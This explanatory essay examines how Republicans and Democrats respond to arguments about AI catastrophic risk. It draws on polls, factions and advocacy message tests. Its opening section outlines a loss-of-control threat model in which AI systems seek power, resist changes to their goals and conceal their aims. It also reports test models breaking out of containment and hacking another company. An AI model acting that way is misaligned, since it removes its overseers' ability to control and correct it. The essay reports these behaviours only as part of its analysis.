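# How conservatives and progressives respond to arguments about AI risk, and how advocates have tried to reach each

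## The arguments, the audiences and the worry about a party split

AI safety advocates are people and groups who press for rules to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence, meaning the risk of very large harms such as an AI-aided biological attack or AI systems escaping human control. Many worry most about existential risk, the possibility that AI kills humanity or permanently removes its control over its own future. The rules they want apply mainly to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. In the United States, lasting national rules need support from both Republicans and Democrats, so advocates have tried to win over each party and spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections.

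### The existential-risk argument

In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists, company heads and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence gives no reasons. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, an essay from a nonprofit that advises people on careers, lays out the reasoning in roughly these steps:

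1. Companies will probably build AI systems that pursue long-term goals, because a system that can carry a project through for months is worth far more than one that answers questions.
2. Such systems may seek power. Developers train models instead of programming them line by line, and they cannot reliably choose which goals result. In one experiment that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot. Almost any long-term goal, including a wrong one, is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, resists changes to its goal and gathers resources.
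3. Capable enough systems could succeed in taking control. The essay imagines hundreds of millions of copies of one roughly human-level system, doing much of the economy's work and concealing their aims until people can no longer stop them.
4. People may build these systems anyway, because they wrongly believe them safe or because they fear that a rival company or country will get there first.

Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers to estimate the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070, and their answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, while forecasters with strong track records put it at 0.38%. All of these estimates predate today's AI systems.

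Evidence from the systems themselves is also mixed, so politicians can cite serious people whether they want to believe the argument or dismiss it. 80,000 Hours concedes that nobody has seen substantial evidence of AI systems developing dangerous power-seeking tendencies unprompted. Bengio and colleagues, who wrote with guidance from over 100 experts, judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas. That judgment used evidence only up to December 2025. During 2026, models under internal testing at OpenAI broke out of their closed environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), a review, still finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, but recommends continued monitoring.

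### The concerns that compete with it

Extinction competes for the public's attention with other worries about AI, most of them easier to picture. Workers fear for their jobs. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could affect the tasks in around 60% of jobs in advanced economies, although early studies found no effect on overall employment but some decline for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Parents worry about what chatbots tell children. Privacy campaigners object to AI-powered surveillance and the trade in personal data. Researchers who study bias point to software that judges loan applicants, job seekers or criminal suspects differently by race or sex. Residents near planned data centers, which house the computers that run AI, fear higher electricity bills.

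Some people who work on these harms have regarded talk of extinction as a distraction. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe the "deeply-felt criticism" from researchers who thought the letter favoured speculative dangers over existing harms. These critics said that talk of extinction drew money and regulators' attention away from real victims. People on the safety side answered that fixing bias alone might be futile if a far larger disaster followed. Bristow and colleagues consider the division into two camps a caricature, since both groups distrust the companies and support many of the same policies.

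On the right, the word "safety" became suspect for a different reason. *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (Axios, 2024) describes how companies adjusted their products to curb bias and hate speech, sometimes so clumsily that an image generator might portray America's founding fathers as Black. Conservatives took this as proof of "woke" AI, and Elon Musk began using "safety" to mean removing such limits. According to Kate Gage's *The AI Factions*, a guide to AI politics, the word can still mean extinction risk, discrimination, the protection of children or, to its opponents, a trick big companies use to get rules that suit them. Voters who tell a pollster that AI safety matters may have any of these meanings in mind.

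### The policies at issue

The same few measures recur in bills, polls and campaigns:

- Testing before release would require someone to check a new model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. A bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would give the Department of Energy a related job, which *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes as evaluating how likely loss of control and other serious incidents are.
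- Independent audits would bring in outsiders to examine whether a company's safety measures exist and work.
- Incident reports oblige developers to tell the authorities when something goes dangerously wrong, as California's law SB 53 does.
- Liability rules decide when people whom an AI system has harmed can make its developer pay.
- Preemption is a federal measure that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws, with or without a national standard in their place.
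- A halt to superintelligence would ban the development of AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The Future of Life Institute released a statement in October 2025 calling for such a ban, to last, in the wording that the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reprinted, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in".
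- Limits on data centers restrict or suspend their construction. New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, a one-year pause, in 2026.

### Why neither party has one position

Republicans have conflicting instincts on AI. Leicht's *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* lists loyalty to small government, suspicion of technology companies, and the desire to keep American jobs and stay ahead of rival powers. A Republican who distrusts both regulators and Silicon Valley has no obvious way to vote on a bill to regulate technology companies. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes AI sceptics who fear for workers, families and local communities, and who think too much power is passing to "a tiny and unaccountable elite". President Trump's White House has mostly sided with faster development. Humans First, a group with roots in the Tea Party movement,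 organised protests against data centers, but people familiar with the administration told Axios that the group had no influence there (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026).

Leicht thought that the left had not yet met an AI question that truly stumped it. Data centers have since come close. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the one-year pause, while the progressive state senator Kristen Gonzalez, who had wanted three years, toured the state to press for a stronger law. Unions disagree too. The building trades want the construction jobs, while two unions representing teachers and professors fund a group that campaigns against AI-industry money. Democrats also argue about whether hostility to technology companies wins votes at all. In *AIPolitics 18*, Saunders discusses a paper in which Dave Vorland, a former Biden official now at the industry-aligned Chamber of Progress, argues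 that this hostility cost the party working-class voters and young men. Vorland's employer has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Still, the polling Saunders reports gives it some support, since seven giant technology firms averaged a net favourability of +34, while "Big Tech" as a category stood at −2.

### Six factions

Because party labels explain so little, a finer breakdown is useful. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide updated just after the November elections, sorts the people who shape AI politics into six groups. Several of these groups work through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

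| Faction | Main belief or concern | Role in the 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | AI means abundance; regulation entrenches big firms and helps China; one federal law should override the states | Leading the Future, a super PAC network with money from investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman |
| AI Safety | Advanced AI could be catastrophic; frontier companies need binding rules now | Public First, a network that backs candidates in both parties; the AI company Anthropic gave its nonprofit $40 million |
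| AI Ethics | Bias and discrimination | Influence, but no election spending |
| AI Populists | The problem is who controls AI, not the technology | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, with money from tech workers, unions and Democratic donors |
| MAGA Populists | Child safety, Big Tech and data centers | No super PAC of their own; industry and safety groups both courted their candidates |
| Pragmatists | The text of bills | No campaign spending |

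The map comes from the progressive side of politics. Gage is executive director of the Higher Ground Institute, which says it "helps progressive organizations" use new technology, and an earlier edition of the guide presents the AI Populists as a wing of the progressive movement. A conservative author might well have drawn the right in more detail, with separate places for religious conservatives and China hawks. But McQue (2026), in NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, supports the basic picture by also rejecting the idea of two opposing sides.

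The factions form alliances across party lines. Gage finds that the left-wing senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders oppose preemption alongside the libertarian Republican Rand Paul, Hawley and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The factions also disagree internally. Some in AI Safety want all frontier development shut down, while others regard Anthropic, which builds frontier models while warning about them, as the best hope.

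### What a party split would mean

When an issue turns partisan, one possible result is issue polarization, in which a gap grows between the two parties' positions. For example, if support for mandatory testing started at 70% in both parties and two years later was 50% among Republicans and 80% among Democrats, a 30-point gap would have opened.

Politicisation is the process by which an issue becomes a subject of party conflict. It can happen well before voters polarize, or without their polarizing at all. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argued that Trump's action against state AI regulation had set up the opposing sides for the midterm elections, although more than 70% of likely voters in a May 2025 survey wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy.

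A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, and voters may adopt that position as their own. After Hochul's order, a White House official told Axios that "Democrats want to stifle innovation". A Republican who had never thought about data centers could learn from that remark which side to take.

Issue ownership means that the public sees one party as the natural champion of an issue, as many Americans see Democrats on the environment. Salience is how much an issue matters to voters, as distinct from what they think about it. Someone may favour audits of AI companies but still choose a senator based on grocery prices.

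Advocates fear that these will combine. Party leaders would start fighting over AI, voters with no settled view would follow them, and the parties would move apart until one was identified with the issue and the other defined itself in opposition.

A party split would hurt advocates in Congress first. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and one party rarely has that many. After the Democrats' gains in November 2026, a bill must also pass a Democratic House and then go to a Republican president. A split would also make policy less durable. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office, and even a statute depends on agencies that the next president will run. A rule that lasts four years may expire before the AI systems that some advocates fear most have been built.

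Bristow and colleagues cite climate change and Covid-19 as cases in which division and politicisation weakened the response to a shared problem. They add that when opinions line up by political camp, a cause loses its "surprising validators", people whose support carries weight because nobody expected it. Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, both signed the superintelligence statement, but in a fully partisan debate one of them probably would not have.

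Not everyone in AI politics wants to avoid a party fight. The AI Populists hope to make Democrats the party that stands up to AI-industry money, and *AI politics polarization and chaos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tells safety advocates to treat politicisation as imminent. A party that controls a state government can also pass AI laws there without the other party's support, at least until Congress preempts them.

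### What the evidence can show

Polls record the opinions people state when asked. The answers depend on the wording of the question, and respondents can agree without giving anything up. Message tests record how people react to an argument, but without a control group, researchers cannot separate the argument's effect from what the audience already believed. Many of the groups that pay for such tests have a stake in the result.

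To establish cause and effect, researchers need an experiment that randomly assigns people to see different messages or party cues. Any difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, can then be attributed to the message or cue. The usual weakness of these experiments is a lack of realism, because participants answer minutes after reading a text and no opponent rebuts it.

Conduct in office is harder to fake, since a recorded vote can drive away a lawmaker's donors or allies. But lawmakers' motives are still unclear. A senator may oppose preemption to defend states' rights and have no opinion about superintelligence. Voters' choices also have real consequences, but they have even more causes. Gage warns that the effect of spending by the AI Populists' groups in 2026 is hard to separate from the national swing to Democrats, who flipped more than 40 House seats, because most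 of the candidates the groups helped defeat were Republicans.

Most of the evidence of every kind comes from the United States, where voters choose between two parties and most of the leading AI companies are based. It may not apply well to countries where neither is true.

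## What independent polls find among Republicans and Democrats

Universities, news organisations and the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling institute, have asked Americans about AI many times since 2025. Unlike the advocates who commission their own polls, none of these organisations campaigns for or against AI rules. Their polls agree that most Republicans and most Democrats worry about AI and want the government to do more about it, though the share is usually larger among Democrats. The parties differ most on whom to trust with the job and on whether safety is worth falling behind China.

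### Concern about AI

Since 2021 Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. It surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025. Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Only about one in ten in each party were more excited.

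Republicans and Democrats have reached similar levels of concern about AI, after several years in which Republicans were more worried. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, when the Republican share was 59%. The Republican share then fell nine points to 50%, while the Democratic share rose five points to 51%. Trump's return to office may explain some of the later movement, but most of the rise among Democrats came between 2021 and 2023, when Biden was president.

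An October 2025 survey that asked a different question found much the same. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society. On a five-point scale, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the top two points.

Republicans and Democrats differ more in how strongly they worry about AI than in whether they worry at all. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 adults, conducted in March 2026. It found that 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, but 49% of Democrats were "very concerned", compared with 28% of Republicans. Most of the concerned Republicans were only somewhat concerned, which may matter more to a campaign than the totals, since people who feel strongly are more likely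 to call a senator or change their vote.

The party gap on whether AI is developing too fast varies a good deal from poll to poll. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults in which 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist* that ended on June 1, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said "too quickly". The Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago polled 2,140 adults on September 24–28 for the AP-NORC poll, and 64% answered "too fast". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats gave that answer, but only about half of Republicans did.

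Republicans may have changed their minds over the summer, when Trump publicly attacked AI "doomers". But the two pollsters also used different panels and slightly different questions, which can produce different results for a subgroup, and at least one earlier poll had already found a partisan gap. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, from early 2026, reports that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think AI use was moving too fast. A single pollster would have to repeat the same question to show whether Republican opinion changed.

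### Support for regulation

Between February 17 and March 20, 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% chose "too little". The share was 77% among Democrats, 72% among independents and 53% among Republicans.

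*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's full table of results, reports that 39% of Republicans thought the government had done "about the right amount" to regulate AI and only 7% thought it had done "too much". Among Democrats, 9% chose "too much". So Republicans who do not want more regulation are mostly content with what exists, and very few voters in either party want less. Even among the small group who expected AI's effect on the country to be "very positive", 43% thought the government had done too little.

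Other pollsters also found majority support in both parties, though the gap between the parties varied widely. Republicans were slightly more supportive of AI regulation than Democrats in a February Vanderbilt University poll, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*. In a May Fox News poll of registered voters, 80% said regulations should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, and 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

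In a six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on October 5, most registered voters thought that the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), adds that a third of Republicans thought this of the administration and that 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation. A poll later in October by a Democratic-aligned pollster also found that 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation (Navigator Research, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

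In the oldest poll in the table below, from April 2025, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked whether the government should strictly regulate AI. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues) describes the results.

| Poll | When | Sample | Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Amherst (Eichen and colleagues) | April 2025 | US adults | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% |
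| Vanderbilt (Axios) | February 2026 | 1,032 adults | Favour regulating AI | 56% | 61% |
| Annenberg (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | February–March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| Quinnipiac (Quinnipiac University Poll) | March 2026 | 1,397 adults | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 88% | 59% |
| Fox News (Balara) | May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Put protecting the public ahead of innovation | 83% | 77% |
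| Reuters/Ipsos (商傳媒) | October 2026 | Registered voters | Want stricter regulation of AI | 80% | 61% |

Apart from the Fox question, which did not ask whether to regulate at all, Republican support ranges from 53% to 61%, while Democratic support ranges from 56% to 88%. The wording of the questions may explain why Democratic support varies more. It is highest, and the party gap is widest, on the question of whether the government is doing enough. In 2026 that meant the Trump administration, so Democrats could answer no because they disliked the president as well as because they wanted more regulation. The Democratic lead disappears on Vanderbilt's question, which is about regulation in general. Some of the party gap in these polls therefore probably reflects views of the administration rather than disagreement about AI.

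Eichen and colleagues go further and argue that party has no real effect on support for regulation, because it made no significant difference once they controlled for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Ideology and party overlap heavily in the United States, so controlling for conservatism also removes much of the effect of being a Republican. A member of Congress would find the raw 12-point difference among constituents.

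### When a gap between the parties is real

Chance alone makes a poll's sample differ from the country. The margin of error reported in news stories applies to the whole sample. The margin is larger for one party's supporters, and larger still for the difference between two parties.

Take a poll of about 1,000 adults that includes 440 Republicans and 440 Democrats. If around half of a group supports some rule, the usual 95% margin for that group is

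1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 440) ≈ 0.047, or ±4.7 percentage points.

The gap between the parties combines two such errors. Because the errors are independent, their squares add:

√(4.7² + 4.7²) ≈ ±6.6 points.

In Vanderbilt's poll, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulation. The margin of error on that five-point gap is ±6.6 points, so the true difference could be anything from a Republican lead of nearly 12 points to a Democratic lead of almost two. The poll is good evidence that majorities in both parties favour regulation, but it doesn't show that Republicans favour it more.

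These margins are too small because they don't account for weighting. Pollsters rarely get a perfect cross-section, so they count some respondents more heavily than others to match the population on traits such as age and education. This makes the results noisier, and the design effect measures by how much. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a design effect of 1.68, which means that margins grow by a factor of the square root of 1.68, or about 1.3. Its margin for the whole sample of 1,330 is therefore ±3.5 points, compared with ±2.7 for a simple random sample of that size. The same adjustment turns the ±4.7 in the example into ±6.1, and the ±6.6 into ±8.6.

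Some of the gaps in the table are well beyond what sampling error could explain. Annenberg interviewed 646 Democrats and 519 Republicans, and its 24-point gap has a margin of error of roughly ±7 points after weighting. The six-point gap in the Fox poll is doubtful. Pew found a one-point difference in concern with a sample about five times as large as Vanderbilt's, which makes a real gap of more than a few points unlikely. None of these calculations covers errors from the wording of questions or from the kinds of people who refuse to take part.

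### Existential risk

A voter can want AI regulated because of fake videos or electricity bills without having thought about human extinction. Fewer polls have asked directly about extinction.

Eichen and colleagues found in April 2025 that 56% of Americans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity, including 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. That seven-point gap could be chance in a poll of ordinary size. Politico asked a starker question in September 2026, shortly after people inside Anthropic had warned that AI could kill everyone. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll three weeks later, 62% of registered voters feared that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. Figures this high require support from more than one party's voters.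 Even if Democrats and those who lean toward them made up 45% of a sample and all of them agreed, reaching 63% would require about a third of everyone else to agree.

These three results do not show that the fear grew between 2025 and 2026, because the polls worded their questions differently. Agreeing that AI "will threaten the future of humanity" means making a prediction, though many kinds of harm could count as a threat. The phrase "could destroy humanity" is specific about the harm, but people need only think it possible to agree. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 2% could reject the first statement and accept the second. None of the polls asked how likely people thought the disaster was, which is what experts argue about.

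Someone can agree that AI might destroy humanity and still worry more about something else. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines turn on people. But he worried most about the loss of jobs, starting with truck driving, and thought he could do nothing about AI's future course. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI risk, said of the Reuters/Ipsos results that AI is not most Americans' top issue and should not be.

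Republicans and Democrats agree more on the aim of keeping AI under human control. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, including majorities of both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure this. But this aim is hard to oppose, and the pollsters did not mention its possible drawbacks in the question.

### China and the divided Trump vote

The downside politicians mention most often is losing ground to China. When AP-NORC asked people to rate the government's priorities one at a time, slightly fewer than half rated competition with China highly important, far below the share who wanted human control. Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to China and economic growth, and less to the environment.

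People can endorse every priority when they rate each one separately. Politico's September poll made respondents choose between priorities, and they disagreed. Goddard reports that although 63% of the public thought AI might destroy humanity, the public was split over whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead of other countries.

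Trump voters disagree about whether to put AI safety ahead of competition with China. Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda*, published in May 2026, compared 2024 Trump voters who identify with the MAGA movement with those who do not. Respondents chose between making sure AI is safe and well regulated, even if China develops faster as a result, and developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Among non-MAGA Trump voters, 54% chose safety, while MAGA voters split evenly, 42% to 42%.

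Among MAGA voters, 55% thought the administration had done enough to ensure that the United States leads the world in AI, compared with 43% of non-MAGA Trump voters and 26% of Kamala Harris voters. Non-MAGA Trump voters were more likely than MAGA voters to expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, by 51% to 42%.

Voters who identify with MAGA were closer to the White House's position than Trump's other supporters were, even though the loudest Republican critics of the AI industry, such as Steve Bannon, come from the MAGA side of the party. Loyalty to Trump may influence these voters more than anything Bannon says about AI. If so, safety advocates may find it easiest to reach the Republicans least attached to the president, although even in the MAGA group, less than a majority favored developing AI quickly.

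Politico also found that only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market. About three in four preferred either strict regulation or broad principles that companies would work out for themselves. Dean Ball, who led the drafting of the White House's AI Action Plan, concluded that Republican voters were "not buying" the case for no regulation. That seems right, but the three-in-four figure combines both options, so it doesn't show a majority for strict rules. The broad-principles option is close to the voluntary commitments Trump announced that autumn. Trump voters were evenly split on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, with 42% on each side and 16% unsure.

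### Jobs

Most Democrats (78%) and Republicans (61%) in Quinnipiac's March poll thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters considered AI a threat to American workers. Fewer named competition from foreign workers (74%), large corporations (73%) or illegal immigration (60%), which has been Trump's signature issue for a decade. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, more than four in ten Democrats and a similar share of Republicans expected AI to widen the income gap.

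Two polls from the same month differ on whether Democrats are more worried than Republicans about AI's risk to their own jobs. In the Annenberg survey, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. When Quinnipiac asked 800 employed adults how concerned they were that AI might make their job obsolete, 24% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans were somewhat or very concerned.

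Chance does not easily explain this, since Annenberg's 18-point gap has a margin of error of about nine points. The wording probably explains part of it. A cut in hours is much easier to imagine than the disappearance of an occupation, and Democrats may be more ready than Republicans to expect the milder harm. How pollsters count independents could matter too. Annenberg counts people who lean toward a party with that party, which leaves only 115 independents. In Quinnipiac's poll, 34% of independents were worried, a higher share than in either party, so counting some of them with the parties would change the comparison. Until someone explains the discrepancy, a campaign should not assume that Democrats are more afraid for their own jobs. It can much more safely assume that supporters of either party believe AI will destroy jobs in general.

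### Trust in regulators and in the parties

Americans who want AI regulated mostly doubt that their government can do it. Whether Republicans or Democrats doubt it more has depended on who is president.

Pew asked in 2024, under Biden, how much confidence people had in the US government to regulate AI effectively. It asked again in February 2026, under Trump. Gottfried and colleagues report the share with little or no confidence:

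| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans and leaners | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats and leaners | 54% | 74% |
| All adults | 62% | 67% |

The five-point rise in the total combines a 20-point loss of confidence among Democrats with a nine-point recovery among Republicans. Readers could easily miss this in polls that publish only a total. The early-2026 Fox News poll found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a view that, according to the poll, had been largely consistent since 2023.

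In a separate Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats. Majorities of both parties distrusted China (81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats).

This seems to conflict with the 61% of Republicans who lacked confidence in the government in 2026, but time had passed and the questions differed. "The U.S.", in a list with China, prompts a patriotic comparison, while "the U.S. government" brings to mind federal agencies, which many Republicans have disliked for generations. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found Republicans divided, even with their own party in charge, on whether government policy would ensure appropriate use, while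 most Democrats and independents thought it would not.

Voters have no settled view of which party handles AI better. In April 2026 a Fox News poll put Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%, within the margin of error. In September a New York Times/Siena poll put Republicans ahead by 42% to 40%. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, notes that this lead was also within the margin of error, but that AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%.

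The format of the question explains some of this. Nearly everyone in the Fox poll picked a party. In the Quinnipiac poll, 13% volunteered that there was no difference between the parties and 16% had no opinion. When AP-NORC offered distrust of both parties as an answer, about four in ten people chose it, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their side was better equipped. A March NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters found similar distrust of both parties, according to The Washington Times (2026).

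Democrats and Republicans differ much more about AI when a question names politicians. Annenberg asked whether Harris, as president, would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight subjects. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, and AI drew the most answers of "about the same" (24%). The researchers took this as a sign that AI was less polarized than other issues. That is fair as a comparison, but the gap was still much larger than the 24 points that separated the same respondents on whether the government had done too little about AI.

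### What agreement that "AI should be regulated" leaves open

The 65% who told Annenberg that the government has done too little may disagree about what it should do. One voter in that group might want a federal agency to test frontier models before release, and accept a delay of months. Another might want parents to be able to sue chatbot companies in state courts, but oppose a bill to create the testing agency because they regard any new federal agency as a danger in itself.

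The gap between the parties depends on the question, even within a single poll. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Republicans supported stricter AI regulation, but only 43% supported limits on building data centers. Trump has championed data centers as a way to keep the country competitive. Among Democrats, 80% supported stricter regulation and 69% supported the limits. In the May Fox poll, the parties differed by six points on protecting the public. They split more widely on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently, with about six in ten Democrats choosing coordination and about six in ten Republicans choosing independence. The question about coordination is much more relevant to advocates who think that only an international agreement can control superintelligence, since they need voters to support one.

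In two polls, voters in both parties preferred federal AI rules to state ones by about two to one or more. Politico found that 59% of Trump voters and 51% of Harris voters thought the federal government should set the rules, while about a quarter of each preferred the states. In the Annenberg survey, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to favor federal leadership, by 57% to 48%, and only 15% of each party chose the states. Neither poll shows majority support for preemption, because a third of Annenberg's respondents were unsure and people who prefer federal rules may not want to cancel state laws before federal ones exist.

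In the Fox poll, 54% of voters also thought the technology industry should have "a great deal" of responsibility, slightly more than the 51% who said this about the federal government and the 39% who said it about the states. Respondents could give that answer for all three. The word "responsibility" is also ambiguous, since some people may mean that companies should police themselves and others that companies should pay for the damage they cause.

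Republicans and Democrats can still agree when proposals become specific. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tested measures drawn from bills in Congress and from international bodies. These included a government test for AI programs that make critical decisions, such as those on hiring and health insurance claims; labels on deepfakes; and a ban on deepfakes in political campaigns. The program's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) found that every proposal won two-thirds of both Republicans and Democrats in nearly all of the competitive states and districts surveyed.

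Those proposals even included international treaties, one of them to regulate large-scale AI programs. Yet six in ten Republicans told Fox that the country should act independently. The results probably differ because Fox offered independence as the alternative, a word that appeals to voters who like "America First", while the Maryland researchers described specific treaties and their purposes. A Republican may dislike coordinating with foreigners in principle and still want a treaty against weapons that can fire without a human command, though opponents of such a treaty would campaign on that principle.

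## Commissioned polls and message tests

Universities and news organisations rarely ask about a particular bill or survey voters in a particular group of states, so groups with a stake in AI policy pay for their own polls and message tests. These studies are informative, but the sponsor decides what to ask and which results to publish.

### Why sponsors want results by party

Even if a poll shows that 70% of Americans support a rule, a lawmaker may worry that the other 30% could dominate their primary. Republicans in safe seats have more to fear from other Republicans than from Democrats, so a poll of Republican voters reassures them more than a national poll. In a swing seat, support from both parties matters more, because it makes the lawmaker's vote harder for an opponent to attack. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead the Public First network, calls AI "a great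 issue to run on" in an article carried by TechYes (2026). He thinks most politicians have only begun to notice how strongly voters feel about guardrails.

Sponsors time their polls to coincide with legislative debates. On May 22, 2025, the House narrowly passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. A week later, Common Sense Media urged the Senate to remove the ban in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI Laws* (2025). TechNet, an association of technology executives, polled voters on June 3–4 and reported in *New Poll* that Republicans were the most likely to believe that a "patchwork" of state laws would make it harder for the country to compete. On June 18, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group that promotes marriage and family life, surveyed 763 people who had voted in 2024. Toscano and Bailey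 (2025) published the result in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*.

All three polls supported their sponsors' positions. This can happen without anyone cheating, because sponsors ask questions they expect to do well on and don't have to publish polls that go badly.

### The AI Policy Institute's polls

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) wants public oversight of AI to reduce catastrophic risk from superintelligence, and its sister organisation, the AI Policy Network, lobbies for legislation. AIPI surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports as its main result that 78% chose mandatory safety standards, including 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans, while 8% chose no regulation.

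The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) gives the question's wording. Under "regulatory guardrails", developers of advanced AI would have to take safety measures, including steps to prevent AI "from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control". Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and developers would face no additional rules. AIPI says its central questions present regulation "with the counterargument attached", but this question mentions no drawback of guardrails. Hardly anybody in Washington defends the "no regulation" option, either. Even Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders help fund Leading the Future, has sent Congress a nine-part proposal for federal AI policy.

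The AI Policy Institute had asked the same question in competitive seats earlier in the year. Its *New Polling* (2026) covers 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts, polled in January, and 3,969 in eight states with Senate races, polled in February. Voters favored guardrails by 81% to 8% in the districts and 81% to 6% in the states. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network concluded that voters wanted "AI legislation now".

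These samples are large, but lawmakers care about opinion in their own district or state. If AIPI spread its interviews evenly, it spoke to about 280 people in each House district and 500 in each state. With 280 people, the margin of error is at least ±6 points. That is precise enough to show that a district prefers guardrails to no regulation, but of little use on questions where opinion is more evenly split.

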